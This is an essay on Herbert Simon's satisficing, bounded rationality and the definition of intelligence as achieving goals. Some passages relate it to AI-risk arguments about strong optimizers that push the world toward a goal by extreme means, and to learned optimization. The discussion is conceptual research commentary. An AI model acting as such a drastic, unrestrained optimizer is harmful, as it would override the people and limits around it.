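# Satisficing, bounded rationality and the idea of intelligence as maximization

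## Maximizing, satisficing and what counts as a strong optimizer

Satisficing means looking through options until one meets a set standard, then taking it without asking whether a better one exists. Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American social scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, introduced the word in the 1950s. He offered it as an alternative to the dominant view in economics, in which a rational agent surveys everything it could do and picks the best. He called the broader subject bounded rationality, meaning rational choice by an agent with limited information, time and computing power.

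The rivalry matters outside economics because much of the worry about advanced AI is based on an agent that picks the best option. Many arguments in that field assume that a sufficiently capable system will push very hard towards whatever goal it has. Simon argued for decades that real problem solvers mostly can't find the best option and settle for one that is good enough. Yet he also measured a system's intelligence by its ability to achieve its goals, which sounds much closer to the view behind those worries. How his two ideas fit together depends heavily on what "maximizing" means.

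### The maximizing picture

A maximizer is an agent that picks the option with the highest value among all those open to it. Since most actions have uncertain results, the standard theory works with expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome of an action, weighted by its probability and summed:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\, U(s)$$

Here *a* is an action, *s* an outcome, *P(s | a)* the probability of *s* if the agent takes *a*, and *U(s)* a number for how much the agent values *s*. The maximizer calculates this sum for every available action and takes the one with the largest total.

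The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry without the umbrella is worth 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the maximizer takes it.

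If the outcomes keep the same order but their values change to 4 for encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for free, taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. Leaving it is now the better choice. A maximizer therefore needs to know how much better each outcome is than the next, as well as how they rank.

A satisficer can choose without comparing every option. Suppose the walker has an aspiration level (the standard that separates satisfactory from unsatisfactory outcomes) of 4, and leaving the umbrella at home comes to mind first. On the original numbers that option scores 4, which meets the standard, so the walker leaves without the umbrella. Taking it would have scored 5, but the walker never considered it.

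In the umbrella case, the theorist supplies the whole table of options, probabilities and values. Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), lists what the classical model requires of a chooser who isn't given that table. The chooser must know all the alternatives and know, or be able to compute, the consequences of each. The chooser must also be certain how it values those consequences now and will value them later, and be able to compare them on one consistent measure, however different they are.

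Defenders of the model reply that the agent needn't do any of this consciously. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences meet a few consistency conditions, an agent who acts on them maximizes the expected value of some utility function, whether or not the agent knows it. The economist Milton Friedman went further and defended models on which people behave *as if* they maximized, whatever goes on in their heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes this shift from how people reason to what they choose, and reports that Simon thought it a mistake. He wanted to know how people solve hard problems with limited resources, which "as if" models leave out by design.

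### Herbert Simon

Simon came to the problem by studying bureaucracies, and his book *Administrative Behavior* (1947) was about how organizations make decisions. In 1955 he published a formal model of how choosers with limited information and computing capacity satisfice. In a companion paper of 1956 he wrote that "organisms adapt well enough to 'satisfice'; they do not, in general, 'optimize'", a sentence that machine learning researchers still quote. By 1956 he had also built the Logic Theorist with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw. It proved theorems of logic, and historians often call it the first AI program. In a 1976 essay he drew the distinction between two kinds of rationality described below, and in 1978 he received the Nobel prize in economics.

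### Two senses of "rational"

Simon began his 1976 essay *From substantive to procedural rationality* by asking why economists and psychologists hardly read each other, though both study rational choice. He answered that they mean different things by "rationality."

Behaviour is *substantively* rational when it suits the agent's goals, given the conditions and constraints the agent faces. Once the goals are set, the environment alone determines which choices are rational. Simon's example is finding the cheapest adequate diet. From the prices and nutritional content of the available foods, the minimum intakes of protein, vitamins and minerals, and a range for calories, a standard method called the simplex algorithm will find the answer, which does not depend on the shopper's psychology.

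Behaviour is *procedurally* rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. Here the test applies to the process that led to the choice. Simon's example is the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a given set of cities. A best route certainly exists, and in principle one could find it by listing every route and comparing lengths. With twenty cities there are already about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, which would take a machine checking a billion a second nearly two years, and each further city multiplies the work. For such problems, Simon argued, it's pointless to prescribe the best solution. A useful theory would tell people which procedures find good solutions for a reasonable amount of computing. (He overstated the case by calling the exact optimum infeasible for problems of any size. Mathematicians have since solved particular instances with tens of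 thousands of cities, using methods that avoid listing the routes. His point about listing them stands.)

The two kinds of rationality can differ even in very simple settings. In one experiment that Simon described, people watch a random sequence in which 70% of the symbols are X and 30% are O, and earn a reward for each correct guess about the next symbol. Always guessing X would be right 70% of the time, but almost everyone hunts for a pattern instead. They end up guessing X about 70% of the time and are right on only 58% of guesses (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The only exceptions Simon knew of were expert game theorists at the Rand Corporation. Hunting for a pattern is plainly an error when judged by its result, but it looks more defensible as a procedure, since sequences in ordinary life usually do have patterns. Simon did not make this defence himself.

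### Search, stopping standard and effect

Debates about whether an agent "maximizes" tend to conflate three questions. The first is how the agent searches, whether it has all its options in front of it or must find them one at a time. The second is what standard makes it stop searching, which might be proof that nothing better exists or an option that meets its aspiration level. The third is how far its behaviour pushes the world towards its goal. Any of these can vary while the others stay fixed.

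In his Nobel lecture, Simon treated search and stopping as separate concepts, and he used the economist George Stigler as an example of someone who had separated them. In Stigler's 1961 analysis of buying a second-hand car, the buyer doesn't know every car on the market and has to search, as in Simon's account, but stops by an optimizing rule: keep looking until the cost of further search equals the expected gain. Simon had worked out the same equivalence in 1956 for a person selling a house. He didn't think it rescued the maximizer, because estimating the costs and returns of further search is itself a hard problem, added to a situation that was already too complicated. A searcher who stops on reaching an aspiration level doesn't need to make that estimate.

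A single system can also combine maximizing and satisficing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that machine-learning engineers often choose one quantity to optimize, such as a classifier's accuracy, and set acceptable levels for the others, such as running time and the rate of false alarms.

Simon sometimes used "satisficing" more loosely. In operations research, the mathematical study of practical decisions, an analyst can simplify a problem until the exact optimum is computable, or keep the detail and look for a satisfactory answer. Simon counted both as satisficing, though the first approach maximizes within a simplified model. The difference matters for AI because a system that maximized within a crude model of the world might behave very differently from one that stopped once it met a set standard.

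The question about effect matters most for AI, and it is surprisingly independent of the other two. The diet program maximizes in the strictest sense, because it finds the cheapest diet and can show that no cheaper one exists. But its only effect on the world is to print a shopping list. According to the studies Simon drew on, a chess master seldom considers as many as 100 branches of the enormous tree of possible continuations, and stops on finding a move that is good enough for the position. By both of the other tests, the master satisfices. Yet masters can play many weaker opponents at once, spend a few seconds on each move, and usually win whatever their opponents try.

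A chessboard limits the damage, but not every setting does. A company that wants to double its sales might look at three plans and adopt the first one that will do it, which is satisficing as Simon defined it. If that plan is to buy every competitor in the country, the effect is drastic, because the company's standard shortened the search without limiting what the chosen plan could do.

### What makes an optimizer strong

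In the sense relevant to worries about AI, a strong optimizer is an agent that keeps pushing the world towards its goal as far as its abilities allow, including by extreme means. This definition is based on the agent's effect on the world, so an agent can meet it whether it compares every option or stops at the first acceptable one.

The essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. One of its examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by starting from a guess and repeatedly adjusting it in whichever direction reduces the error. If someone overwrites the guess with another moderate positive number while the program is running, it still arrives at the same answer. A team of builders behaves similarly.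 If a vandal knocks down a wall, the builders put it back up, and the house still ends up matching the blueprint.

The square-root program stops once the slope of its error function falls below a tiny threshold, rather than running until it reaches the exact answer, so in form it is a satisficer in Simon's sense. The threshold is so strict that stopping there hardly affects the result. Perhaps this shows that an aspiration level can be set so high that meeting it is nearly the same as maximizing.

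*The ground of optimization* treats strength as a matter of degree. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley will recover from a nudge, but a barrier will stop it. If the system also includes a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot will lift the ball over the barrier. The more kinds of obstacle a system overcomes, the stronger its optimization. The essay also describes a different measure, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, under which optimization is stronger the less likely it is that an outcome at least as good as the actual one, by the agent's own preferences, would have come about spontaneously.

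Neither measure has won general agreement. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* states that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. Dovetail, a research group that tries to give a mathematical account of agents, nevertheless thinks the danger of powerful AI comes from its ability to "strongly optimize" the environment. One hard case is a bottle cap, which drastically narrows where the water in a bottle can end up, though nobody would call it an optimizer. Another is that for any sequence of choices, one can invent a utility function that those choices maximize. Dovetail doesn't consider this a serious threat to the idea, but it does mean that knowing a system maximizes *some* utility function doesn't help predict how drastic its behaviour will be.

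A strong optimizer can also be narrow. Dovetail's *Domain-limited optimization* describes systems that optimize along only a few dimensions of the world, however powerfully they do so. A chess master playing a game is one example. Fears about advanced AI concern optimization that is both strong and broad, and Dovetail hypothesizes that engineers could build very powerful optimizers safely by confining them to a few dimensions. The group only speculates about which branch of mathematics might make this hypothesis precise.

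The process that made an agent doesn't settle what the agent is like. Engineers train AI systems by pushing up a numerical score, but the trained system isn't necessarily trying to push anything up, though people often assume it is. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) separates what a system is optimized *to do* from what it optimizes *for*, if it optimizes for anything at all. Evolution may be an example in the other direction. In a talk written up in Sensorimotor AI's *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of RL under Evolutionary Light* (2026), Mani Hamidi used Simon's 1956 sentence to argue that evolution merely satisfices and doesn't climb towards any objective. If he is right, a satisficing process produced human beings, who build houses and put the walls back up when they fall.

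Simon's argument that agents with limited knowledge and computing power satisfice is about how they search for options and when they stop. It is unclear how much this tells us about the prediction that capable AI will be a strong optimizer, which is about the AI's effect on the world. If agents satisfice only because they lack computing power, having more of it might turn them into maximizers. If they stop because their goal requires only a "good enough" result, it is still an open question whether that goal restrains the means they use to reach it. Present AI systems acquire their habits in training, so part of the answer has to come from observing what they do.

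## Simon's case that limited choosers satisfice

Simon gave the fullest statement of the case for satisficing in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), where he proposed replacing the "economic man" of textbook theory with a more realistic chooser. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, point out that the phrase "bounded rationality" doesn't occur in the 1955 paper and first appeared in Simon's work in 1957, but the idea is already there.

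Simon began by treating a chooser's mental limits as a fact about its situation. Anyone planning a runner's race takes the runner's top speed as given, and Simon thought limits on calculation should be treated the same way. Part of what economists call the "environment" is therefore inside the chooser's body. He then asked what it makes sense for a chooser to do with the abilities it has, separately from how it could increase those abilities to choose better.

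### The classical rules

Simon's model contains the actions open to the chooser, the smaller set of actions it actually considers, the possible outcomes, and a pay-off *V(s)* for how much the chooser values each outcome *s*. Each action *a* could lead to any of a set of outcomes, *S*ₐ. With these parts he wrote down the rules that economists and game theorists already used. A chooser who knows exactly what each action will bring takes the one with the highest pay-off. A chooser who knows only the probabilities maximizes expected utility. A chooser who doesn't know the probabilities can follow the max-min rule, which picks the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad:

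$$\max_{a \in A}\; \min_{s \in S_a} V(s)$$

Under this rule, the walker deciding about an umbrella would take it, because the worst result with the umbrella is worth 5 and the worst without it is worth 0.

These rules make the heavy demands on the chooser that Simon later listed in his Nobel lecture, and they do not allow for unforeseen consequences. Simon claimed that there was a "complete lack of evidence" that people do or could meet such demands in choices of any complexity. He knew that he was arguing from missing evidence. He allowed that the unconscious might be a better decision-maker than the conscious mind, and he described the basis for his own alternative as "casual empiricism". In 1955 satisficing was a model of how people might plausibly choose, and it was not tested until later.

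### Looking for an outcome that will do

The model's main simplification is to reduce the pay-off to two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. Simon gave the example of someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. He raised the objection that $16,000 and $25,000 would both count as satisfactory, although any sensible seller would rather have $25,000. He replied that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse $16,000 without knowing whether anyone will offer $25,000. He added that if extra money matters less and less to the seller, a two-valued pay-off may be a fair approximation of what the seller wants. The reply about timing is better, because the approximation is only good if the value of money levels off sharply near the acceptable price, and most sellers would still care about another $9,000.

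With a two-valued pay-off, the chooser can proceed in two steps. It first looks for a set of outcomes, *S′*, that are all satisfactory. It then looks for an action whose possible outcomes, *S*ₐ, all lie in *S′*. Such an action guarantees a satisfactory result.

The guarantee makes this rule more cautious than the word "satisficing" suggests. When the standard applied to the average result, the walker with an aspiration level of 4 could leave the umbrella at home. Under the 1955 rule the same walker has to take it, because leaving it might mean getting wet, which is worth 0. Simon's earlier draft, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1953), a memorandum for the Rand Corporation, also listed a rule that accepts any action whose expected pay-off reaches the threshold, and another that accepts an action if the chance of falling below the threshold is small enough. He dropped both from the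 published paper. The published rule forbids gambles that usually turn out very well but occasionally ruin the chooser, which a rule based on the average could accept.

The chooser saves effort mainly by examining only some of the possible actions. It starts with a rough idea of which actions lead where, decides which outcomes would be satisfactory, and investigates only the actions that seem to lead to them. Simon thought chess players did much the same. On the twentieth move, White has some idea of which positions ten moves later would clearly be won for White, and picks a move that might lead to one of them. White then works through Black's replies and, if one of them lets Black escape, tries another move. White can find a good move this way without scoring every position on a fine scale.

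Simon tried the procedure on two positions from the middle of a chess game. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, at roughly 32 choices per turn. He found that he had to examine fewer than 100 of them in each position. But two positions are a tiny sample, and they were probably easy ones. In the 1953 draft, he describes them as combinations, which are sequences where one side's threats leave the other few sensible replies, so most variations can be ruled out immediately. In the published paper, he does warn that the method saves work only if the player can recognize a good share of the winning positions as won.

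He drew a similar contrast from linear programming, the family of methods that includes the diet calculation. Checking whether a plan meets a list of constraints is a different task from finding the best plan that meets them. If the planner sets a maximum cost for the diet instead of looking for the cheapest one, cost becomes one more constraint. Once a diet meets every constraint, the planner doesn't need to know whether a cheaper one exists. Simon thought this might be good enough for all practical purposes, provided someone could set the maximum "reasonably".

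### Goals with no common scale

Simon's doubts about a single scale of value went back to his student days. In his Nobel lecture, he recalled a field study of public playgrounds in Milwaukee in 1934–35. The school board and the city's public works department ran the playgrounds jointly. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the programme's aims, yet they argued constantly over how to divide the money between maintaining the grounds and supervising the children. According to his economics books, they should have shifted money from one use to the other until the last dollar did equal good in both. They couldn't, because nobody could measure how much good a dollar did in either. One official thought of a playground as a green space in a crowded city, and the other as a place where children could play together with adult help.

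The 1955 model deals with such cases by giving each outcome a list of pay-offs in place of a single number. Someone comparing jobs might care about salary, climate, pleasantness of the work and prestige, with no rate of exchange between them. Simon's chooser sets a minimum *k*ᵢ for each item on the list and accepts any outcome that reaches all of them:

$$V_i(s) \ge k_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

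The same method works for a group whose members want different things, with one minimum for each member. It also works for an action with uncertain results, if the chooser treats each possible consequence as a separate item and insists on a minimum in every case. Economists usually handle these situations by combining the list into a single number, using weights, probabilities or a set of trade-offs. A chooser who uses minimums doesn't need that number, but has to reject a job that is superb in three respects and falls slightly short on climate in favor of one that barely passes on everything. Most people would want to reconsider their minimum for climate before accepting that.

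### A standard that moves

Several options may be satisfactory, in which case Simon has the chooser take the first one it comes across. A chess player who sees a way to force checkmate normally plays it without looking for another. Which mate the player finds first depends on the order in which the player considers the moves, and Simon admitted that "we have no theory that predicts the order in which alternatives will be examined." This is a large gap, because two people with identical options and standards can choose differently, and the theory doesn't predict which option each will choose. The problem doesn't arise for a person selling a house, who considers offers in the order that buyers make them.

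A person who easily finds satisfactory options comes to expect more, and one who struggles to find any comes to expect less, until an option is good enough. Simon took this idea from psychologists, including Kurt Lewin, who had studied how people's aspirations change with their successes and failures. He said choosers can also look for options they hadn't considered, and that more persistent choosers widen the search more before lowering their standard. He had given students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the odds. They were extremely reluctant to keep to the options he gave them, and tried to invent others that depended less on luck.

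Simon called his account of how aspiration levels change "a vague principle", and Giarlotta and Petralia report that economists still have no generally accepted theory of these changes. In his Nobel lecture, Simon conceded that in the long run a chooser whose aspirations adapt might make the same choices as an optimizer who took the costs of search into account. He still thought satisficing was the better theory, because the satisficer reaches those choices with modest calculation and incomplete information.

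### What the best price costs to find

In the appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon worked out the house seller's problem mathematically. (The Nobel lecture mistakenly places this example in the 1956 paper.) He supposed that each day the seller sets an acceptance price, sells to the highest bidder above it, and otherwise waits for the next day. He proved that the best acceptance price for any day equals the amount the seller would get, on average, by refusing that day's offers and setting the best prices from then on. If there is a last day, on which the seller is sure to sell, the seller can find all these prices by working backwards from it.

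He gave no figures, but a small example illustrates the rule. Suppose the seller has three days and gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000. The seller can't return to a refused offer and has to accept whatever comes on the third day.

The third day's offer is worth $15,000 on average, so on the second day the seller should accept anything above $15,000. Half of all offers are above that, and they average $17,500. A house still unsold on the second day is therefore worth 0.5 × $17,500 + 0.5 × $15,000 = $16,250 on average, so on the first day the seller should accept anything above $16,250. Of all offers, 37.5% are above that, and they average $18,125. The plan is worth 0.375 × $18,125 + 0.625 × $16,250, or about $16,953, on average.

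A satisficing seller who decides that $15,000 is enough, and keeps to that on both of the first two days, gets 0.5 × $17,500 + 0.5 × $16,250 = $16,875 on average. That is $78 less than the maximizer's average, a difference of less than half of one percent.

To use the best plan, the seller needs what Simon called "virtually complete information" about how likely each offer is on every later day. The satisficer only has to compare each offer with one number. But that number has to come from somewhere, and $15,000 does well here because it happens to be the average offer. The same fixed price does much worse if the seller has misjudged the market:

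| Offers range from | Average sale price, best plan | Average sale price, fixed standard of $15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 to $15,000 | $11,953 | $10,000 |
| $10,000 to $20,000 | $16,953 | $16,875 |
| $20,000 to $30,000 | $26,953 | $25,000 |

In the poor market no offer beats the standard, so the seller always takes the last day's offer. In the rich market the seller always takes the first offer. Either mistake costs about $1,950, roughly 25 times the loss from satisficing with a well-judged standard.

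This is why Simon's theory depends so heavily on a standard that moves. The seller he had in mind starts with a high acceptance price and sets a last-resort price low enough to ensure a sale by the final day. The seller then raises or lowers the acceptance price as offers come in, until one beats it, without ever calculating a probability. How close such a seller comes to the best plan depends on how quickly the seller can learn about the market from a few offers, and three days is not much time.

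### An organism in a maze

The 1956 companion paper shifted the focus from the chooser to its environment. Simon imagined a simple organism whose only need is food, which lies in small heaps scattered over a landscape of branching paths. The organism can see a few steps ahead and can store enough food to last for a while. It rests or wanders until it gets hungry, then explores at random until it sees food, and walks to it. It doesn't need a utility function because it never compares one meal with another.

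Whether it survives depends on how common food is, how many paths branch off at each point, how far it can see and how long it can last between meals. Suppose each point leads on to *d* others, no two paths meet, and the organism can see *v* steps ahead. Each step then brings *dᵛ* new points into view. If a fraction *p* of all points hold food, the chance that *n* steps in a row reveal none is

$$(1-p)^{\,n\,d^{v}}$$

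If an organism has four paths to choose from at each point and can see five steps ahead, every step reveals 1,024 new points. If only one point in 10,000 holds food, it will see some about once in every ten steps, and the chance of seeing none in 100 steps is about 1 in 28,000. That chance rises to about 1 in 13 if it can see only four steps ahead. If food is ten times scarcer, even an organism that sees five steps ahead will see none in 100 steps more than a third of the time. So the organism's simple method is safe because of its environment. In a harsher place, or one where rivals ate the food first, a satisficer would need a better method to survive.

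Organisms usually have more than one need. Simon preferred to let the organism deal with its needs in turn, where economists would normally use a utility function to weigh food against water or safety. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) later described two mechanisms that would make this work in a mind that does one thing at a time. One ends the pursuit of a goal, so that no single goal takes over. The other interrupts current activity when something urgent comes up, which Simon thought was roughly what emotions do. An aspiration level is an obvious candidate for the ending mechanism, since an organism that stops eating when it has had enough can then look for water, while one that maximized food would never stop.

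In *Models of Environment*, Miłkowski notes that Simon saw a likeness between his organism and the small wheeled robots, steered by light and touch, that the British neurophysiologist Grey Walter built. Simon also put a man in the organism's place in "The Apple", the only story he wrote, which Club Troppo reproduces in *A short story by Herbert Simon* (2020). Its hero, Hugo, lives alone in a windowless castle with innumerable rooms, a few of which contain a table laid with food. The doors open only one way and are made of glass, so he can see five or six rooms ahead. When he is hungry, he walks until he sees a table and eats what is on it. He spends about three hours a day looking for food and ten wandering, admiring the murals and daydreaming.

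One day, Hugo finds a table set with rye bread, imagines the smell of French bread, and walks on. He begins to dislike the decoration of certain rooms, and he keeps records of which colours lead to which foods. Eventually he plans ideal menus and scores each day, with 10 or 15 points for a favourite food and a penalty when hunger makes him settle for a dull meal. Soon he is walking twenty or thirty miles a day, losing weight and sleeping badly, and his scores are falling.

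The story points to a weakness in the principle of the moving standard, though it isn't evidence. Hugo's standard rises when good food is easy to find, as the theory predicts. It should then fall when he starts to fail, and it does so once, for a few days after he has passed four tables and gone hungry. Then it climbs again, far above anything the castle can supply, and comes down only when he is close to collapse. Simon hinted at a reason in his 1955 paper, where he remarked that an organism "doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese", so experience can change what the chooser wants as well as what it expects to get.

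### Two ways for an analyst to settle

Companies and governments, unlike Hugo, have professional advisers. In his Nobel lecture, Simon pointed out that these advisers face the same limits, since their methods have to work with the data and computers they have. They therefore also have to either simplify the problem or settle for a good-enough answer.

Simon had taken the simplifying route himself in a study with Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth. They wanted a rule for how much a company should produce and how many workers it should employ when demand changes unpredictably. The company can keep production steady by holding extra stock, but the stock costs money. The full problem was often far too heavy to compute, so they assumed that every cost followed a quadratic curve, meaning it contained nothing more complicated than squares of quantities such as the stock held. The best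 rule then becomes a simple linear formula, and the company needs only the average forecast of its future sales rather than the probability of every possible level. This rule is optimal for an imaginary company with quadratic costs, but at best satisfactory for the real one.

Simon said that neither route is better in general. Much depends on whether the details that the simplified model drops matter, and the analyst can't learn that from the model itself.

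### Testing whether people satisfice

Simon thought the best evidence about how people decide came from watching them do it, and he and his colleagues spent years observing decisions inside companies. He argued that data on whole markets couldn't show whether people maximize. Maximizing theory predicts that people buy less of something when its price rises, and they generally do. But Simon cited the economist Gary Becker, who was not an ally of his and had shown in 1962 that many other decision rules, including irrational ones, predict the same thing because a higher price leaves people able to afford less. For the same reason, the drop in purchases doesn't support satisficing either.

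Even records of individual choices do little to test the theory, because it leaves the order of search open. Someone who picks *x* today and *y* tomorrow from the same shelf may have come across them in a different order, so almost any set of choices fits. The economist Mark Dean started from this problem in a lecture, *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* (Dean 2017). If an observer can also see which options a person looks at, and in what order, the theory makes testable predictions. Unless the person has looked at everything, the chosen option should be the last one examined. And the better the best option found so far, the less likely the person should be to keep looking.

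*Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) reports the experiment that has done most to address this difficulty. Students at New York University saw a screen with 10, 20 or 40 options. Each option was a sum of money written out in words as a chain of three or seven additions and subtractions. The students had to work out an option's value to know it, while the researchers always knew which option was best. Most options were worth little, about $4 on average, and a few were worth up to $35. The students also saw a graph of how the values were distributed.

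To track the search, the researchers let 76 students change their selection as often as they liked and paid them for whatever they had selected at a random moment within two minutes. The students learned which moment counted only after the round was over, so they had a financial incentive to keep the best option found so far selected at all times. From these sequences of selections, the researchers estimated, for each kind of screen, the dollar value at which students tended to stop looking.

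| Options on screen | Operations in each sum | Rounds in which students missed the best option | Estimated stopping value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11% | $9.54 |
| 20 | 3 | 26% | $11.18 |
| 40 | 3 | 38% | $15.54 |
| 10 | 7 | 47% | $6.36 |
| 20 | 7 | 59% | $9.95 |
| 40 | 7 | 81% | $10.84 |

Students often missed the best option, and Caplin and colleagues found that the pattern of misses looked a lot like satisficing. Of the 76 students, 68 moved from worse options to better ones far more consistently than if they had clicked at random, as expected of people who work out one option at a time and keep the best. Students mostly continued when their current option was worth less than the stopping value and stopped when it was worth more. This rule fitted about 86% of the observations for the shorter sums and 78% for the longer ones, compared with the half that guessing would have fitted.

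The researchers also tested rival explanations. Students who found a valuable option early finished quickly, so they were not searching for a fixed time. Students also switched to worse options less often than they would have if they had examined everything and merely made arithmetic mistakes. A model based on that assumption, fitted to the data, predicted that students would miss the best option 44% of the time on the hardest screens, but they missed it 81% of the time.

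The harder question is whether the students were satisficing or were maximizers who found arithmetic tiresome. A maximizer who dislikes effort will also stop at a fixed value. Caplin and colleagues worked out the best stopping value *u*\* for a chooser to whom each moment of searching costs an amount *κ* in effort, and who has a probability *q* of working out an option's value in that moment:

$$\int_{u^*}^{\infty} (z-u^*)\, dF(z) = \frac{\kappa}{q}$$

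*F* is the distribution of values on the screen. The left-hand side is the average gain from examining one more option when the best so far is worth *u*\*, and the right-hand side is the average cost of doing so. The chooser should stop once the gain no longer covers the cost. The number of options on the screen doesn't appear in the equation, so it shouldn't affect where a maximizer stops.

The number of options affected where the students stopped. In a version of the experiment where only the final selection counted and there was no time limit, the estimated stopping value for the shorter sums rose from $10.05 with 10 options to $16.38 with 40. If an extra dollar is worth the same to the students whatever they have already found, the equation implies that examining one more sum took effort worth about 32 cents to them with 10 options and about 6 cents with 40. The sums were of the same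 kind, so it is hard to believe that a careful maximizer would find them so much harder to examine when there were fewer of them.

When the computer paid out at a random moment, further search became less likely to affect the payment as the seconds passed, so a maximizer's stopping value should have fallen during the round. The researchers also found no sign that the students' stopping values fell. They suggested that the students may have been following a rule of thumb that works tolerably well in many settings, as Simon had proposed, without adjusting it to each one. They added that in everyday life a longer list of options is often a reason to look further, because it shows a shopper what is available. Students might bring that habit into a laboratory where it serves no purpose.

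The experiment also partly addressed the order of search, which Simon had left open. Of the 76 students, 53% reliably worked down the screen from the top, and they did worse when the best option was near the bottom. In a further experiment with sums of mixed length, students tended to begin with the short ones. *A Satisficing Choice Model*, a study of consumers, likewise collected data on both search and choice, because a satisficer's choice depends on the order in which they evaluate the options.

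Other experiments fit a pure satisficing theory less well. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure from different numbers of options. People were good at picking the best of the items they had looked at, and their rule for when to stop looking combined features of satisficing and optimal search. In *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market*, Brown, Flinn and Schotter (2011) report strong evidence that job-seekers lower the wage they will accept the longer they search, although the usual economic models have it staying constant. Simon's principle of a moving standard predicts this fall, but so does a maximizing model in which the job-seeker's savings are running out. The fall alone therefore doesn't show that people's aspirations adapt in the way he described.

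The experiment with the students' sums also couldn't test the parts of Simon's theory that differ most from maximization. Every option had one true value in dollars, and the students knew from the start what range of values to expect. None of them had to weigh salary against climate or deal with a consequence that nobody had thought of. The researchers also assumed that all students facing the same kind of screen shared one stopping value, apart from random variation, so their estimates can't show how one person's standard changes with success and failure.

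## Simon's account of intelligence as achieving goals

While economists argued over whether people satisfice, Simon was writing programs that solved problems, mostly with Allen Newell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The two had built the Logic Theorist together. In 1975 they shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and gave a joint lecture on what intelligence is and how a machine could have it. They published the lecture in 1976, the same year as Simon's essay on the two kinds of rationality.

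### Two definitions of intelligence

Newell and Simon (1975), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, started from the idea that computers process information to serve some end. They measured a system's intelligence by "its ability to achieve stated ends" in a task full of variations, difficulties and complexities. The difficulties are essential to the definition. A payroll program achieves its end every month but needs hardly any intelligence, because its author could foresee nearly everything that might happen. Newell and Simon thought intelligence would become more visible as people used computers as agents, which have to cope on their own with whatever they encounter.

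Newell and Simon also defined "general intelligent action", using human beings as the standard. A system is capable of it if, in any real situation, it can act in a way that suits its ends and adapts to the demands of its environment, "within some limits of speed and complexity". This is very close to what Simon called substantive rationality, which also takes an agent's limits as given. But the shopper in Simon's diet problem faces limits like prices, which are the same for every shopper, while limits of speed and complexity belong to the system doing the thinking. The definition of general intelligence therefore includes something like bounded rationality.

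Newell and Simon did not quantify these limits, and in practice they compared programs with people. They reported that programs in several fields, including chess, performed like competent amateurs. Only a few reached expert level, such as Arthur Samuel's checkers program and DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from chemical data.

Neither definition depends on how a system works inside. Newell and Simon did hypothesize that general intelligence requires a "physical symbol system", roughly a machine that stores patterns that stand for things and has processes for creating, changing and acting on those patterns. Researchers disagree about whether today's neural networks fit that description, but they can measure how well a network achieves stated goals without settling the question.

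### Searching with limited resources

To explain how symbol systems achieve their ends, Newell and Simon described a system as having a problem when it has a test for solutions but can't immediately produce something that passes. A chess player, for example, can recognize checkmate, but nobody has a procedure that generates a winning line against every defence. They used this distinction to answer a puzzle from Plato's dialogue *Meno*, in which Meno asks how anyone can look for something they don't know, or recognize it when they find it. They argued that people can do this because they can know the test without knowing the solution.

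A system can then generate candidates and test them until one passes, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of the solution. If each step offers *B* choices and a solution takes *D* steps, there are *Bᴰ* sequences to consider. Ten choices at each of ten steps make ten billion sequences. If the system can tell which two choices are most promising at each step, only 1,024 remain. Heuristic search uses rules of thumb to select which candidates to generate and test in this way. The rules can fail, since the only solution may require a discarded choice. Newell and Simon's "heuristic search hypothesis" was that symbol systems, including people, solve problems by heuristic search.

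Newell and Simon argued that problem solvers must search selectively because their resources are limited. A machine that could explore every branch of a growing tree at once, however fast the tree grew, would not need to be selective. They could conceive of such a machine but left it out of their theory because no real computer or person is like that. A real problem solver can do only a little at a time, and for such a system, they said, intelligence consists in "making wise choices of what to do next".

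Simon and Newell, in *Human Problem Solving*, a review of their theory as it stood in 1970, used the Logic Theorist as an example. For its more difficult proofs, the program typically searched a tree of about 50 branches. Finding the same proofs by brute force would have meant examining a number of possibilities that takes hundreds or thousands of digits to write. The programmers made almost no use of the computer's fast arithmetic, because they were trying to reproduce human selectivity and not to exploit speed. (They also thought brute force an unpromising route to good chess, a forecast that later machines overturned.)

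Selectivity works only if the problem has some pattern to exploit. If solutions were scattered at random, no system could be better than any other at finding them, except by luck. It also follows that a lot of searching is no sign of intelligence. Newell and Simon illustrated this with a checkerboard that has lost two diagonally opposite corners, leaving 62 squares. The problem is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover it exactly. Someone could try every arrangement, but a cleverer solver would notice that the missing corners have the same colour, so the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board.

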